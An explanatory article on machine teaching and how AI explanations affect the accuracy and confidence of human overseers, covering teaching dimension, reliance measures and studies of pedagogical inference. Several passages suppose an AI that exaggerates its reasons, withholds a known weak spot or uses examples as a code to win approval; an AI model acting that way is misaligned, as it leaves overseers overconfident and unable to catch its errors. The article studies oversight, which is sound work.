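# Machine Teaching and AI Explanations: When They Make Human Overseers More Accurate and When Only More Confident

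## What does it mean for an AI explanation to teach an overseer?

Machine teaching is the branch of learning theory that studies how to choose lessons. It asks what a teacher who already knows some rule or fact should show a learner who does not. Either party can be a person or a computer program. One pairing has become common as AI systems take on harder work. A person, the *overseer*, must decide whether an AI's answer is right or acceptable, and the AI shows them something besides the answer to help. This addition, which may be reasons, highlights, examples or evidence, is an *AI explanation*. An explanation teaches if seeing it makes overseers judge better, but it can also make them much more confident without improving their judgment.

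### The overseer's problem

Some overseers rate an AI system's outputs during training, and others check what it produces once it is in use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a model to the ratings and then train the AI to produce outputs that the model scores highly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. In one of the paper's examples, an AI tool flags possible bleeding on head scans and a senior radiologist audits the resulting diagnoses. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

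At both stages, overseers often face questions they could not settle alone. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an AI that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that such a contract does what the client wanted. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the difficulty is growing as outputs get longer and more complex with each generation of models, and the mistakes people make under time pressure pass into the systems they train. If a rater approves a bad contract because it looks thorough, the approval counts as a reward, and the AI learns to produce more work that looks thorough.

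*Amplified oversight* is the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems that surpass human experts. It is more commonly called *scalable oversight*, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that "scalable" can also mean spreading oversight over many inputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines the goal as feedback as good as a person would give if they understood every reason behind the AI's output and could reflect on the decision without limit.

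In the contract case, a second AI might help by searching for flaws. If it finds one, the lawyer has a few lines to read and a much easier question to answer.

### Teacher, learner and target

In machine teaching, the teacher knows the *target*, which is what the learner should end up believing or able to do, and designs the lesson to reach it. In *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013), the teacher is "almost omnipotent": it knows the truth about the world, the hypotheses open to the learner, and what the learner would conclude from any set of examples. But it cannot give the learner the truth directly. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who can tell igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic rocks apart and wants her students to do the same. She can only choose which rocks to show them, and her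 choice is the *teaching set*. Machine teaching starts with a belief and looks for the best data to teach it, which reverses ordinary machine learning's search for the best belief given the data.

That search depends on a *learner model*, the teacher's assumption about how the learner forms beliefs from what it sees. A small calculation from Zhu and colleagues shows how an error in this assumption changes what the learner infers. The target is a straight line through the origin with slope 1. The learner pulls every estimate toward zero, so from a single point (x, y) it infers the slope xy/(x² + λ), where λ sets the strength of the pull. A teacher who believes that λ is 1 shows the point (1, 2). If the teacher is right, the learner infers the correct slope, 2/2 = 1. If λ is really 2, it infers 2/3, and if λ is 0, it infers 2.

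The point (1, 2) is not on the true line, which passes through (1, 1). The teacher has exaggerated to offset the learner's caution. An AI that expected sceptical overseers could likewise exaggerate its reasons, and an overseer who was less sceptical than expected would then become too confident.

This theory fits AI explanations loosely in two ways. The teacher in machine teaching is right by definition, whereas an AI is sometimes wrong, and when it is wrong in good faith, it carefully teaches the overseer its mistake. The mathematics also doesn't require a friendly teacher. Zhu and colleagues count an attacker who feeds a spam filter misleading emails as a teacher, and an AI whose reward depends on approval may likewise have its own target.

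### Three things an explanation might teach

An explanation could teach the overseer the answer to the case at hand, how to do the task, or where this particular AI tends to fail, and each of these needs its own test.

If the goal is to teach the overseer the answer to the case at hand, an explanation succeeds when the overseer judges that case correctly with the explanation in view. The overseer need not remember anything afterwards. A sentence from a reliable source that settles a factual question is enough.

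Teaching the task is more ambitious. The overseer should judge new cases better than before, even after the AI and its explanations are removed, just as the geologist's students should be able to sort rocks they have never seen. A test that leaves the AI's help on the screen cannot show this, because a good score might come from the help rather than from what the overseer has learned.

If an explanation is meant to teach where the AI tends to fail, the overseer should get better at spotting wrong answers in a new batch from the same system. This takes little skill at the task itself. An overseer who has learned that a system misreads scanned tables can send every answer based on one to an expert, even if they read such tables no better than before. The lesson is useful only while the system has that weakness.

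*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) provides notation for distinguishing three things an overseer can learn. In it, f is the rule that gives each case its right answer, g is the rule that gives each case the AI's answer, and z marks the cases where f and g differ. The overseer has a rough mental version of each. Learning the answer to one case improves the overseer's version of f at a single point, while learning the task improves it everywhere. Learning where the AI fails improves the overseer's version of z. These are easy to confuse on a single yes-or-no question, because an overseer who can see the AI's answer and knows whether it is wrong also knows the right answer. The differences become clear when there are many cases or more than two possible answers.

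That leaves g. *Fidelity* is how often a person correctly predicts what the AI will say, whether or not the AI is right. Researchers often measure it as a sign that people understand a system, but for an overseer it is at best a means to accuracy. A developer who already knows the right answers can find the AI's errors by comparing its predicted answers with them, but an overseer who doesn't know the right answers can't. If that overseer learned to predict the AI perfectly and took every prediction for the truth, their fidelity would be 100%, but their accuracy would only match the AI's.

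Chen and colleagues generalize this to explanations computed from the AI's own workings, such as a display of the words that most influenced its answer. They assume that the AI's answer is already the best it can give. An explanation derived only from the AI then adds no information about the truth, so it cannot help someone who has seen the answer better understand the truth or the AI's errors unless that person has some relevant knowledge. In their example, highlighting "basketball" can teach an alien who reads no human language that the AI classifies texts containing that string as sport, but the alien still cannot tell whether that classification is correct.

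A human overseer does bring knowledge. Someone who sees that an AI called a hotel review fake because of the word "Chicago" may find the reason irrelevant and reject the answer. That judgment can be wrong. In the dataset that Chen and colleagues discuss, paid writers had made up the fake reviews about Chicago hotels, so the word was a real clue. The result does not cover an explanation that brings in something from outside the AI, such as a document the overseer can check or the AI's error rate on similar cases.

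To teach people where it fails, an AI would have to know which of its answers are wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, conjecture that language models may be unable to fully separate their own truths from their own errors. A developer with a record of the AI's past answers, marked right or wrong, may be better placed to teach people where it fails than the AI is.

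### One hundred answers

The remaining terms are easiest to define with an example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and an overseer must accept or reject each one. The table compares how the same overseer does unaided, with a persuasive explanation for every answer, and with an informative explanation for every answer.

| | Unaided | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
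|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 60) | 42 | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | 16 | 28 | 10 |
| Agreement with the AI (of 100) | 58 | 82 | 64 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 66 | 66 | 84 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.78 | 0.76 | 1.96 |
| Criterion, c | −0.14 | −0.90 | −0.30 |

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are correct, counting both right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. The unaided overseer's accuracy is 42 + 24 = 66. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong answers (16 cases unaided), and *under-reliance* is rejecting right ones (18 cases). The persuasive explanation cuts under-reliance from 18 to 6 but raises over-reliance from 16 to 28, so accuracy stays at 66 while agreement climbs from 58 to 82. With the informative explanation, the overseer accepts just as many right answers but rejects more wrong ones, and accuracy reaches 84.

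Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show how agreement limits accuracy. If an AI is right in 60 of 100 cases and an overseer accepts 82 of its answers, at least 22 of those must be wrong, so the overseer's accuracy can't exceed 78%, however well they choose. The paper also uses "over-reliance" more loosely, to mean accepting more answers in total than the AI gets right. By that measure, the unaided overseer, who accepts 58 answers when 60 are right, relies on the AI slightly too little. Counting case by case shows that 16 of those 58 acceptances are wrong.

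*Discrimination* is the ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures it separately from the overall tendency to accept answers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) applies the theory to people who work with AI advice. For accept-or-reject verdicts, let H be the share of right answers accepted and F the share of wrong answers accepted, and let Z convert a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity is d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), and a higher value means better discrimination. The criterion is c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], and a lower value means that the overseer demands less before accepting. The persuasive explanation greatly lowers c but barely changes d′, so the overseer accepts answers more readily but is no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The informative explanation more than doubles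 d′.

Accuracy alone can hide the difference, and this gets worse as AI systems improve. If the AI is right 80 times in 100 and the overseer's habits stay as they are in the table, the unaided overseer accepts 70% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, for 56 + 12 = 68 correct verdicts. With persuasive explanations, the overseer accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 30% of wrong ones, for 72 + 6 = 78. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would report a ten-point gain, although the overseer now catches 6 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 12. Shi and colleagues therefore report human accuracy separately for the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong. The second figure matters most for oversight because the overseer's job is to catch the AI's errors.

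*Confidence* is how sure a person is, and *calibration* is how closely that confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose the unaided overseer feels 66% sure of each verdict and is right 66% of the time, which is good calibration. The persuasive explanation leaves accuracy unchanged, so if it raises confidence to 85%, the overseer becomes overconfident by 19 points. An informative explanation could raise confidence almost as far, to 84%, but accuracy would rise to match. A rise in confidence therefore doesn't show whether accuracy has improved, and someone has to check the verdicts to find out. The overseer may be unable to tell which kind of explanation is on the screen, since both make the AI's answers look better supported.

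An overseer's confidence in their own verdict differs from their confidence in the AI's answer. An overseer who firmly rejects an answer has high confidence in the verdict and low confidence in the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) defines confidence in the AI's answer as a person's estimate, based only on the AI's words, of the probability that the answer is correct. This confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Yona and colleagues give the extreme case for a model's own confidence scores, and it also applies to people. If 60 of the 100 answers are correct, an overseer who gives every answer a 60% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which 40 to reject.

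## How does a teacher find the smallest set of examples that works?

To tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, an overseer needs some idea of where the AI makes mistakes. A teacher who already knows this can teach it with well-chosen examples, and fewer examples are better because the overseer's time is limited. Learning theorists have worked out the smallest number of examples needed for many kinds of learner, though almost all of these learners are simpler than a person.

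### A cut-off on a line

Zhu and colleagues begin with a line from 0 to 1 that has a cut-off somewhere along it. Points below the cut-off are negative, and points at or above it are positive. The learner knows this and must locate the cut-off to within, say, 0.01.

With random examples, the learner has to wait until a negative and a positive point happen to fall close together on either side of the cut-off. If n points land at random, neighbours are on average 1/(n + 1) apart, so this takes on the order of 100 examples. A learner who can choose which points to ask about can start with the midpoint, find out which half contains the cut-off, and repeat this on that half. Each answer halves the remaining stretch, so seven answers shrink it to 1/128, just under 0.01. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, a negative point just below it and a positive point just above, 0.01 apart.

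For an error of 0.001, a learner needs about 1,000 random examples or about 10 questions, but the teacher still needs only 2 examples. The other methods use examples to search for the cut-off, which the teacher already knows. To make the lesson ten times as precise, she moves the same two points ten times closer together, and their positions take one more decimal place to write down.

A learner with poor eyesight would gain nothing from points a thousandth apart. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* models such a learner by making close pairs harder to absorb, with an effort equal to c divided by the distance between the points. The best lesson then places the points exactly c apart, which leaves the learner unsure about the stretch between them.

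### Ruling out every hypothesis but one

Teaching the cut-off works by elimination. The learner starts with a class of *hypotheses*, the rules that it thinks might be true, and drops any that disagree with an example. A hypothesis that agrees with every example so far is *consistent*. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, which appeared in a journal in 1995, used this idea to measure how hard a class is to teach. In their definition, a teaching set for a target is a set of correctly labelled examples with which only the target is consistent. The *teaching dimension* of a class C is

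TD(C) = max over c in C of (min over T of |T|)

Here c is a possible target, T is a teaching set for c, and |T| is the number of examples in T. For each target, the teacher finds the smallest teaching set. The teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these sets, which is the number of examples needed to teach the hardest target in the class. If a cut-off can fall only between whole numbers, two examples single it out, and the teaching dimension is 2.

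One hypothesis can take far more examples to teach than any other. Suppose there are n points, and at most one of them is positive. If point 5 is positive, the teacher only has to show point 5 with its label, which rules out every other hypothesis. If none is positive, she has to show all n points, because each negative example rules out only the hypothesis that the point shown is the positive one. After n − 1 negative examples, the learner still can't tell whether the last point is positive.

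In oversight, the points might be 1,000 kinds of contract clause, with "positive" meaning that the AI gets that kind wrong. If the overseer assumes the AI has at most one weak spot, one example is enough to show that it fails only on indemnity clauses, but showing that it fails on nothing takes 1,000. An overseer who thinks any combination of failures is possible would have to see all 1,000 kinds, whichever ones the AI actually gets wrong. Even for this overseer, one failure would refute the claim that the AI never fails, while 999 successes would not establish it.

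Goldman and Kearns prove that no class of the same size is harder to teach than this one, and that removing one hypothesis, "none is positive", lowers the teaching dimension from n to 1. Even with that hypothesis included, the class is easy to learn from random examples by the usual measure, the *VC dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. It is 1 here because no hypothesis labels two points positive.

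The two measures differ because a learner given random examples only has to be approximately right. If all 1,000 kinds of clause are equally common, "the AI never fails" and "the AI fails on indemnity clauses" give different predictions for only one clause in 1,000. An overseer satisfied with 99% accuracy could believe either without being taught. That accuracy isn't enough if the indemnity clause is the one that costs the client money.

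A large class can sometimes be taught with few examples. Suppose an AI is reliable only within one range of document lengths, one of contract values and one of dates, each measured in 100 steps. There are about 129 billion ways to choose the three ranges, but Goldman and Kearns show that 2 + 2d examples are enough for d measures, which makes 8 here. Two examples mark opposite corners of the reliable region, and six more lie just outside it, one beyond each end of each range. One failure on a document just too long to be reliable eliminates every hypothesis whose range of lengths extends that far. By contrast, in the class with 1,000 kinds of clause, each success eliminates only one hypothesis.

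### Examples used as a code

If the teacher and learner can agree on a code in advance, one example is enough to teach any hypothesis in a class with enough points. They number the hypotheses and the points, and the teacher shows point 417 to convey hypothesis 417, whatever the point's label. Theorists call this *collusion*. Goldman and Kearns exclude it by requiring a teaching set to work for every learner that chooses a hypothesis consistent with the examples, including learners that have no prior agreement with the teacher.

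Oversight needs a similar rule, because a code removes the overseer's means of checking. A correctly labelled example is evidence because it can eliminate false hypotheses but never the true one. The code doesn't use the labels, so a teacher could pass off a false hypothesis just by showing a different point.

Collusion is harder to define exactly. Simon and Telle (2026) report in *Matching-based Parameters in Machine Teaching* that many models of teaching follow a condition that Goldman and H. David Mathias introduced in 1995, which says that further true examples must not change what the learner concludes. Some recent papers argue that this condition is unnatural in certain applications and propose others.

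Learners can use some knowledge of the teacher's strategy without breaking the condition. *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (2023) describes teaching in layers. The teacher finds the hypotheses that take the fewest examples, assigns them their teaching sets, removes them from the class, and repeats with the rest. In the class where at most one point is positive, the first layer contains every hypothesis of the form "point i is positive", and each takes one example. Only "none is positive" remains, and it now takes no examples, because a learner who knows the scheme can infer that the teacher would have shown a positive point if there were one.

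Layered teaching reduces the number of examples needed for a faultless AI from 1,000 to zero, provided the overseer can trust that a teacher who shows no examples means the AI has no weak spot. A teacher who had missed the weak spot, or preferred not to mention it, would also show none. The *recursive teaching dimension* is the largest number of examples that any layer needs under the best layered plan. Simon and Telle list as a major open problem whether this number is always at most a fixed multiple of the VC dimension. The best bound they cite grows with the square of the VC dimension.

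### The teacher's problem as a formula

The teaching dimension counts examples and accepts nothing short of certainty. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, gives a more general formulation that can trade accuracy against effort:

minimise over D: R(θ̂) + η·E(D), subject to θ̂ = A(D)

D is the teaching set, and A is the learner's way of drawing conclusions, so A(D) is what the learner concludes from D, written θ̂. The *teaching risk* R(θ̂) measures how far θ̂ is from the target θ*, for example as the squared distance between them. E(D) is the effort of teaching with D, often just the number of examples, though some examples can count for more than others. The weight η sets how much more teaching risk the teacher will accept to save one unit of effort.

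The problem has two levels because the learner is usually solving a problem too. Many learning programs choose the hypothesis θ̂ that best fits the data they receive. The teacher controls θ̂ only through her choice of D, so she has to work out what the learner would conclude from each possible D and compare the results. An attacker can use the same formula, because the target θ* doesn't have to be true.

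The teaching dimension is a special case in which the effort is the number of examples, and the risk is zero if only the target remains and infinite otherwise. Zhu and colleagues give two other versions of the problem. In one, the teacher minimizes effort while keeping the risk below a limit. In the other, she minimizes risk within a fixed limit on effort, such as ten minutes of an overseer's time.

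The choice of version affects who gets taught. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners* considers a learner who must estimate an average and whose starting opinion weighs as much as k examples. If each example takes c units of effort to teach, the best number to show is 1/(2c) − k. When c is 0.05, a learner with k = 1 gets nine examples, one with k = 4 gets six, and one with k = 10 gets none, because examples would barely change that learner's estimate. A developer who trained overseers this way would not teach those with the most fixed opinions. If the developer set a limit on the risk instead, they would have to teach those overseers too.

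### How the learner's habits shorten the lesson

A linear classifier sorts items by which side of a boundary they fall on. The boundary is a line if the items have two measurements, a plane if they have three, and a *hyperplane* if they have more. A learner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with its examples can't identify the boundary from one example on each side, because countless boundaries at different angles pass between the two.

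A support vector machine (SVM), a standard learning program, chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap on both sides. With two examples, that boundary lies exactly halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. The teacher can therefore teach an SVM the target boundary exactly with only two points that mirror each other across it, whether the items have two measurements or 2,000. The points don't have to be close together, as they did for the cut-off on a line. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) extended the teaching dimension to learners like this, which use optimisation to choose one hypothesis.

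For many classes, there is no such neat construction, and the teacher has to search. Goldman and Kearns show that her search is the same as *set cover*, a classic computer science problem. Each possible example "covers" the wrong hypotheses it would eliminate, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together cover them all. Set cover is *NP-complete*, meaning that no one knows an algorithm that always solves large cases quickly.

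A *greedy* teacher picks the example that eliminates the most wrong hypotheses, then the one that eliminates the most of those left, until only the target remains. The resulting set may not be the smallest. Suppose there are six wrong hypotheses, and example P eliminates numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5, example Q eliminates 1, 2 and 3, and example R eliminates 4, 5 and 6. The greedy teacher starts with P, because it eliminates four, and then needs both Q and R to eliminate 3 and 6, so she uses three examples when Q and R alone would be enough. The ratio between the length of a greedy lesson and the shortest possible one grows at most with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 wrong hypotheses, a greedy lesson is at most about eight times as long as the shortest.

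When an AI teaches people about itself, the method starts with a list of wrong beliefs they might hold about it. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) applies machine teaching in this way to a robot that is learning a person's preferences. The robot chooses the statements that most efficiently correct the person's beliefs about what it has learned.

### An AI that fails on long documents

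Suppose an AI answers questions about contracts and gets them wrong whenever a document is longer than 40 pages. A developer knows this and wants to teach it to an overseer through examples. If the overseer believes that only length matters, the developer again has to teach a cut-off on a line. The developer can teach the exact rule by showing a correct answer about a 40-page lease and a wrong answer about a 41-page patent licence.

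An overseer who also suspects that topic matters could instead conclude from that pair that the AI can't handle patent licences. The table lists seven rules such an overseer might consider and what each predicts for four documents.

| The AI fails on | 40-page lease | 41-page lease | 40-page patent licence | 41-page patent licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything over 40 pages (the truth) | right | wrong | right | wrong |
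| Patent licences | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Patent licences over 40 pages | right | right | right | wrong |
| Patent licences, and anything over 40 pages | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Leases | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Leases over 40 pages | right | wrong | right | right |
| Leases, and anything over 40 pages | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |

The original pair, the 40-page lease and the 41-page patent licence, fits all of the first four rules. Adding a wrong answer about a 41-page lease eliminates "patent licences" and "patent licences over 40 pages". That leaves the true rule and "patent licences, and anything over 40 pages". Adding a correct answer about a 40-page patent licence eliminates the remaining false rule.

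No smaller set works for this overseer, because each of the four documents is the only one that can eliminate a particular false rule. For example, "leases over 40 pages" differs from the truth only on the 41-page patent licence. But if the developer knew that the overseer suspected patent licences and had no doubts about leases, two documents would be enough again. The original pair failed because its topics matched the overseer's suspicion. A correct answer about a 40-page patent licence and a wrong answer about a 41-page lease would eliminate all three false rules about patent licences and still establish the cut-off.

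With more topics, the number of examples needed depends on what kinds of rule the overseer will consider. If each topic might have its own cut-off, the developer needs a success and a failure for every topic, or 20 documents for ten topics, even though topic makes no difference. An overseer needs far fewer examples if they think of failure as a combination of conditions that must all hold, such as "long, scanned and in French". Goldman and Kearns show that r + 2 examples teach such a rule when r conditions matter, no matter how many other conditions the learner suspects.

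If length is the only condition that matters, r is 1 and three documents are enough. Two should be long documents on which the AI fails, and they should differ in every other suspected respect, such as a scanned French lease and a typed English patent licence. Because the AI fails on both, none of the features that differ can be required for failure. The third should be a short document that otherwise matches one of the first two and on which the AI succeeds, which shows that length is required. But this overseer has not considered that another feature might cause failures by itself, whatever the length. If the short document is a typed English patent licence, the AI could still fail on every scanned document, and its results on these three would be the same.

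### What changes when the learner is a person

In all these lessons, the teacher knows the target exactly. Developers can usually only estimate from test records where an AI starts to fail. If they show a success at 40 pages and a failure at 41, the learner will infer a cut-off that is exact to the page, however weak the evidence behind it. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners* suggests that an uncertain teacher could aim at a range of beliefs instead of a single value, so that the learner ends up about as unsure as the teacher. Real failures are also irregular. If the AI gets a tenth of its answers about long documents right, a learner that drops every rule contradicted by an example will drop the best available rule after seeing one correct answer about a 60-page contract.

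The teacher is also supposed to know how the learner learns. Zhu says that a "good enough" model of a human student will do, and it takes experiments on people to find out how good that is. Overseers also differ. Zhu, Liu and Lopes, in *No Learner Left Behind*, consider a teacher who must give the same lesson to a whole group. Suppose the overseers in a group must learn an average, such as the typical size of an AI's pricing errors. Their starting guesses span one unit, and each overseer gives that guess as much weight as one example. A single overseer could learn the average from one suitably chosen example. To bring the whole group within 0.05 of the truth, a shared lesson needs nine examples, or 36 if the overseers give their starting guesses as much weight as four examples. Dividing the overseers into subgroups by starting guess takes fewer examples. With one example per subgroup, five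 subgroups are enough in the first case and eight in the second.

A teacher who doesn't know the learner well can monitor the learner's progress during the lesson. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studies learners that adjust their current estimate a little after each example and keep nothing else. The best example for such a learner is easy, meaning the current estimate is not far off on it, but still moves the estimate toward the target. The teacher should favour easy examples early on, but harder ones become worth showing as the remaining error shrinks. Even a teacher with full knowledge of these learners usually can't finish in two steps. Under favourable conditions, the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the precision required, as it does for a learner who asks its own questions.

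People also forget and misread examples. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, study learners that sometimes misjudge whether a hypothesis fits an example. A strict eliminator, which permanently rejects any hypothesis that seems to conflict with an example, can lose the true one through a single mistake. The risk grows with the length of the lesson. If an overseer reviews 100 kinds of clause and has a 1% chance of misjudging each success as a failure, the chance of finishing the lesson without wrongly rejecting "the AI never fails" is only 37%.

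A learner that makes mistakes is safer counting how many examples each hypothesis fits and choosing the hypothesis that fits the most. Telle and colleagues work out a small case with two hypotheses and two possible examples. The learner misjudges whether a hypothesis fits the harder example 20% of the time, and the easier one 10% of the time. Either example alone would teach an error-free learner. This learner succeeds with probability 0.64 when given the harder example, 0.81 when given the easier one, and 0.89 when given both. Because extra examples add reliability, the "smallest set that works" is no longer well defined.

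Telle and colleagues also tested GPT-5-nano, a small language model, as the learner. The target was one of the numbers 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and a lesson was a single number that only the target divides. They first measured how often the model misjudged divisibility for each number. Lessons that used numbers with few such mistakes failed less than 10% of the time. Some of the other lessons, just as informative to an error-free learner, failed more than half the time, and a few failed every time. They chose a weak model because stronger ones make almost no mistakes on this task. People checking long contracts probably make many mistakes, so they may learn more from a short document with an obvious error than from one right at the cut-off.

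Elimination also depends on the truth being among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose the AI fails on documents with tables, and most long documents have them. An overseer who considers only length sees the 40-page success and the 41-page failure, drops every cut-off but one, and becomes certain of a false rule. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners* handles such cases by redefining the target as the closest hypothesis the learner has. That may be the most accurate belief the overseer can reach, but they still have no reason to be less certain of it. They would need to see a result that no length cut-off could explain, such as a wrong answer about a ten-page contract full of tables.

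## How do people reason about what a teacher chose to show them?

People think about why a teacher picked an example, unlike a learner who works purely by elimination. This lets them learn more from fewer examples, but it also means a lesson can mislead them even if everything in it is true.

### A toy with one function or two

Suppose a learner thinks a toy is equally likely to have one function, A, or two functions, A and B. Someone then sets off A. If this was an accident, a one-function toy was certain to do A, but a two-function toy was just as likely to do B. By Bayes' rule, the learner's belief that the toy has only A should rise from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

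Now suppose a teacher who knows the toy demonstrates A and stops. If the toy had two functions, a helpful teacher would probably have shown both. If she would show only A one time in ten when the toy has two functions, the learner's belief in "A only" should be 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91. The learner sees the toy do the same thing in both cases, so the extra confidence comes entirely from the teacher's choice not to show anything else.

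The table follows a learner through 200 toys, 100 of each kind.

| Who sets off A | Toys on which the learner sees A alone | Learner's belief in "A only" | How often "A only" is then true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone, by accident | 150 | 67% | 67% |
| A helpful teacher whom the learner trusts | 110 | 91% | 91% |
| A teacher who never shows B but whom the learner trusts | 200 | 91% | 50% |

Trusting the helpful teacher makes the learner more confident and more accurate. A learner who always picks the likelier answer judges 190 of the 200 toys correctly, compared with 150 after accidents. With the teacher who never shows B, the learner judges only 100 correctly and is 91% sure that each two-function toy has just one function.

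### The teacher's equation and the learner's

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this kind of inference with two linked equations:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) P(h) / Σ over h′ of P_teacher(d | h′) P(h′)

h is a hypothesis, d is the data the teacher might show, and P(h) is how likely the learner thought h was before seeing the data. In the first equation, a teacher who knows that h is true favours data that will make the learner believe it. The exponent α sets how strongly she favours such data. At zero she picks at random among true examples, and at very high values she picks only the best. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout, so the probability that she picks particular data is proportional to how strongly the learner would then believe h. The second equation is Bayes' rule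 for a learner who knows how the teacher chooses. The learner weighs each hypothesis by how likely a helpful teacher would be to pick those data if it were true.

Each equation depends on the other, so one way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random and repeat the calculation until the answers settle. If the teacher of the two-function toy starts out equally likely to show A, B or both, a learner who sees A alone believes "A only" with probability 0.75 and the truth with probability 0.25. Seeing B, or both functions, would make the learner certain of the truth. A teacher who anticipates this shows A alone with probability 0.25/(0.25 + 1 + 1), or 1/9, which is close to the one in ten assumed above. The learner's belief in "A only" then rises to 0.90. Another round takes the teacher's probability to 1/21 and the learner's belief to 0.95, and with further rounds that belief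 approaches certainty. The equations describe where such reasoning would end up, and Shafto and colleagues don't claim that people go through these rounds in their heads.

### Do people teach and learn this way?

In the first of three experiments, 73 undergraduates played a game about locating a rectangle on a board. Teachers saw the rectangle and clicked on points to help someone else find it, and the computer marked each point as inside or outside. When teachers had two points to place, they put 87% of their inside points in the corners, after adjustment for area, and 97% of their outside points in the zone nearest the edge. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen two inside points tended to draw a rectangle with those points in its corners.

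By Goldman and Kearns's formula for two dimensions, a learner who only rules out rectangles that don't fit the points needs six points to be certain of the right one. A learner who also trusts the teacher's choice of points can make a good guess from two. However, the experiment's comparison group chose their own points, so they didn't see the same evidence as the learners with a teacher.

The second experiment varied the examples separately from what people were told about their source. The items were 27 "widgets" that differed only in the length of a line. Twenty-eight people each picked three widgets to teach the range of lengths, and nearly half picked one short, one medium and one long. Another 84 people saw three widgets and rated how likely various other lines were to be widgets. Some saw a teacher's selection and others saw a random draw. In each group, the experimenters told some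 people that a teacher had chosen the widgets and others that the widgets had been drawn at random.

People who believed a teacher had chosen the widgets accepted a narrower range of lines. The range was narrowest among those who saw randomly drawn widgets but believed a teacher had chosen them, so a false account of where the examples came from was enough to make people draw narrower conclusions.

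The third experiment tested how 86 undergraduates inferred causes. Suppose someone switches on variable 1 twice, and variables 2 and 3 come on both times. Variable 1 might cause the other two directly, or it might cause 2, which then causes 3. A teacher who had the chain in mind would also have switched on 2 alone, to show that 3 came on without 1. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the demonstrations favoured direct causation more strongly than those who believed the demonstrator was still working out the answer.

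In the first and third experiments, learners who had taught first showed all seven effects the model predicted, while those who had only been learners showed four. Most overseers have never had to select an AI's explanations, so they may make these inferences less consistently than the model predicts.

### Children who stop looking

A learner who takes a teacher's silence as evidence that there is nothing more to find has less reason to keep looking. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, tested this on 85 preschoolers at a science museum, using a toy that squeaked, lit up, played music and had a hidden mirror. One group watched an adult say she would show how the toy worked, make it squeak twice, and leave the child to play. For a second group, she did the same but then broke off, saying she had to write something down. A third group saw her discover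 the squeak by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration.

Children who had received the complete lesson spent 68% of their playing time on the squeaker, compared with 53% after the interrupted lesson and 38% after the accident. They also found an average of 0.72 of the other three functions, while the other groups averaged between 1.15 and 1.3. The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison because those children saw the same demonstration with the same introduction, but the interruption gave them another explanation for why the adult had shown only one function.

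As part of a study of 148 Hungarian preschoolers, Zsoldos and Király (2025, *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*) repeated the complete and interrupted lessons with a new toy and found averages close to the original ones.

| | Kinds of action tried, 2011 | Other functions found, 2011 | Kinds of action tried, 2025 | Other functions found, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lesson | 4.00 | 0.72 | 4.44 | 0.72 |
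| Interrupted lesson | 5.30 | 1.30 | 6.16 | 1.34 |

The drop in kinds of action was statistically significant. The drop in functions found (p = 0.044) did not meet the stricter threshold that Zsoldos and Király used because they were making two comparisons. Since the averages were so similar to the first study's, the result looks more like a weak confirmation than a failure to replicate.

In their new condition, which is more informative, children found a function by themselves, and the adult then told them, "This is how this toy can be played with!" These children spent as much of their time on that function as children who had watched a demonstration, but on average they tried 5.75 kinds of action and found 1.09 other functions. A possible reason, according to the model, is that the adult had endorsed the function but hadn't chosen which one to reveal, so the children could infer less from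 not being shown others.

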